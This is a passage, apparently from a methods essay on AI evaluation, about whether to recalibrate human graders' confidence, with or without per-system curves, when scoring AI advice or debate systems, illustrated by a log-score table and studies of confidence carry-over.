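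*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) gives some evidence that calibration changes people's decisions. Some participants had help calibrating their own confidence before they used an AI's advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, although they didn't agree with the AI significantly more or less often overall. An evaluator who wants to know what calibrated graders would conclude would therefore have to calibrate them before running the sessions.

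### When to fit the curve

An evaluator can use the graders' probabilities unchanged, fit one curve before the graders have any contact with the system, or fit a separate curve for each system. Suppose that before any contact, graders who say 90% are right 75% of the time, so their curve has a slope of 0.5. They then use three systems and are still right 75% of the time with each. The first system leaves their stated confidence at 90%, the second raises it to 99%, and the third lowers it to 75%. The table gives their average log scores, where higher is better.

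| What graders say after using the system | No correction | Curve from before contact | Separate curve for each system | Slope of the separate curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.94 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.5 |
| 99% | −1.67 | −0.97 | −0.81 | 0.24 |
| 75% | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.81 | 1 |

Without a correction, the score measures how good graders' beliefs are after they use the system. It includes the overconfidence they already had, so it depends partly on who the graders are. If the evaluator assigns graders to systems at random, this overconfidence affects all the systems' scores in much the same way, and the ranking in the table is the right one for people who will act on their own confidence.

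When each system has its own recalibration curve, the score measures how much a reader who knew how far to trust the graders' answers for each system could learn from them. All three systems tie because the graders were equally accurate with each.

The curve from before contact corrects the graders' original overconfidence and still penalizes the system that pushed them to 99%. But it assumes that they stay overconfident. The third system eliminated their overconfidence, so the curve corrects them a second time and makes their probabilities underconfident. That system now ranks below the one that left their calibration unchanged. This could easily happen with debate, which improved calibration in the COVID-19 experiment.

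It can also be hard to fit a recalibration curve to probabilities the grader gave before she had contact with the tested system. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%, because she knew nothing about the story. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from probabilities this close to 50% about how she uses the rest of the scale. The evaluator would have to fit the curve on some other task, such as judging arguments from a textbook, and hope that it also applied to the debates.

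"Before contact" may have to mean before contact with any AI system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 participants to predict whether different people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI whose average confidence was 80%, and 40 more alone. When working with the AI, they stated their own confidence before seeing its answer to each question. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's, and some of this shift remained when they worked alone again. Their accuracy didn't change.

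A grader who uses one system in the morning may carry some of its effect on their confidence over to another system in the afternoon. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each grader only one system, or reduce it by varying the order of systems across graders. Crowdworkers who grade AI answers every day may have no baseline confidence that is unaffected by AI.

Telling people after each question whether they were right weakened the effect. With this feedback, Li and colleagues found that no significant shift remained in the final part. Feedback is therefore useful for training graders, but it can make a test misleading if the system's real users won't get any. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every session, so their judges may have learned to be more careful than ordinary users would be.

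For most evaluations of advice or persuasion, the uncorrected score seems to be the best main result. The evaluator can still fit a separate curve for each system and publish the slopes without using them to change the scores. In the table, the slopes of 0.5, 0.24 and 1 show which system made people overconfident and which one removed their overconfidence.
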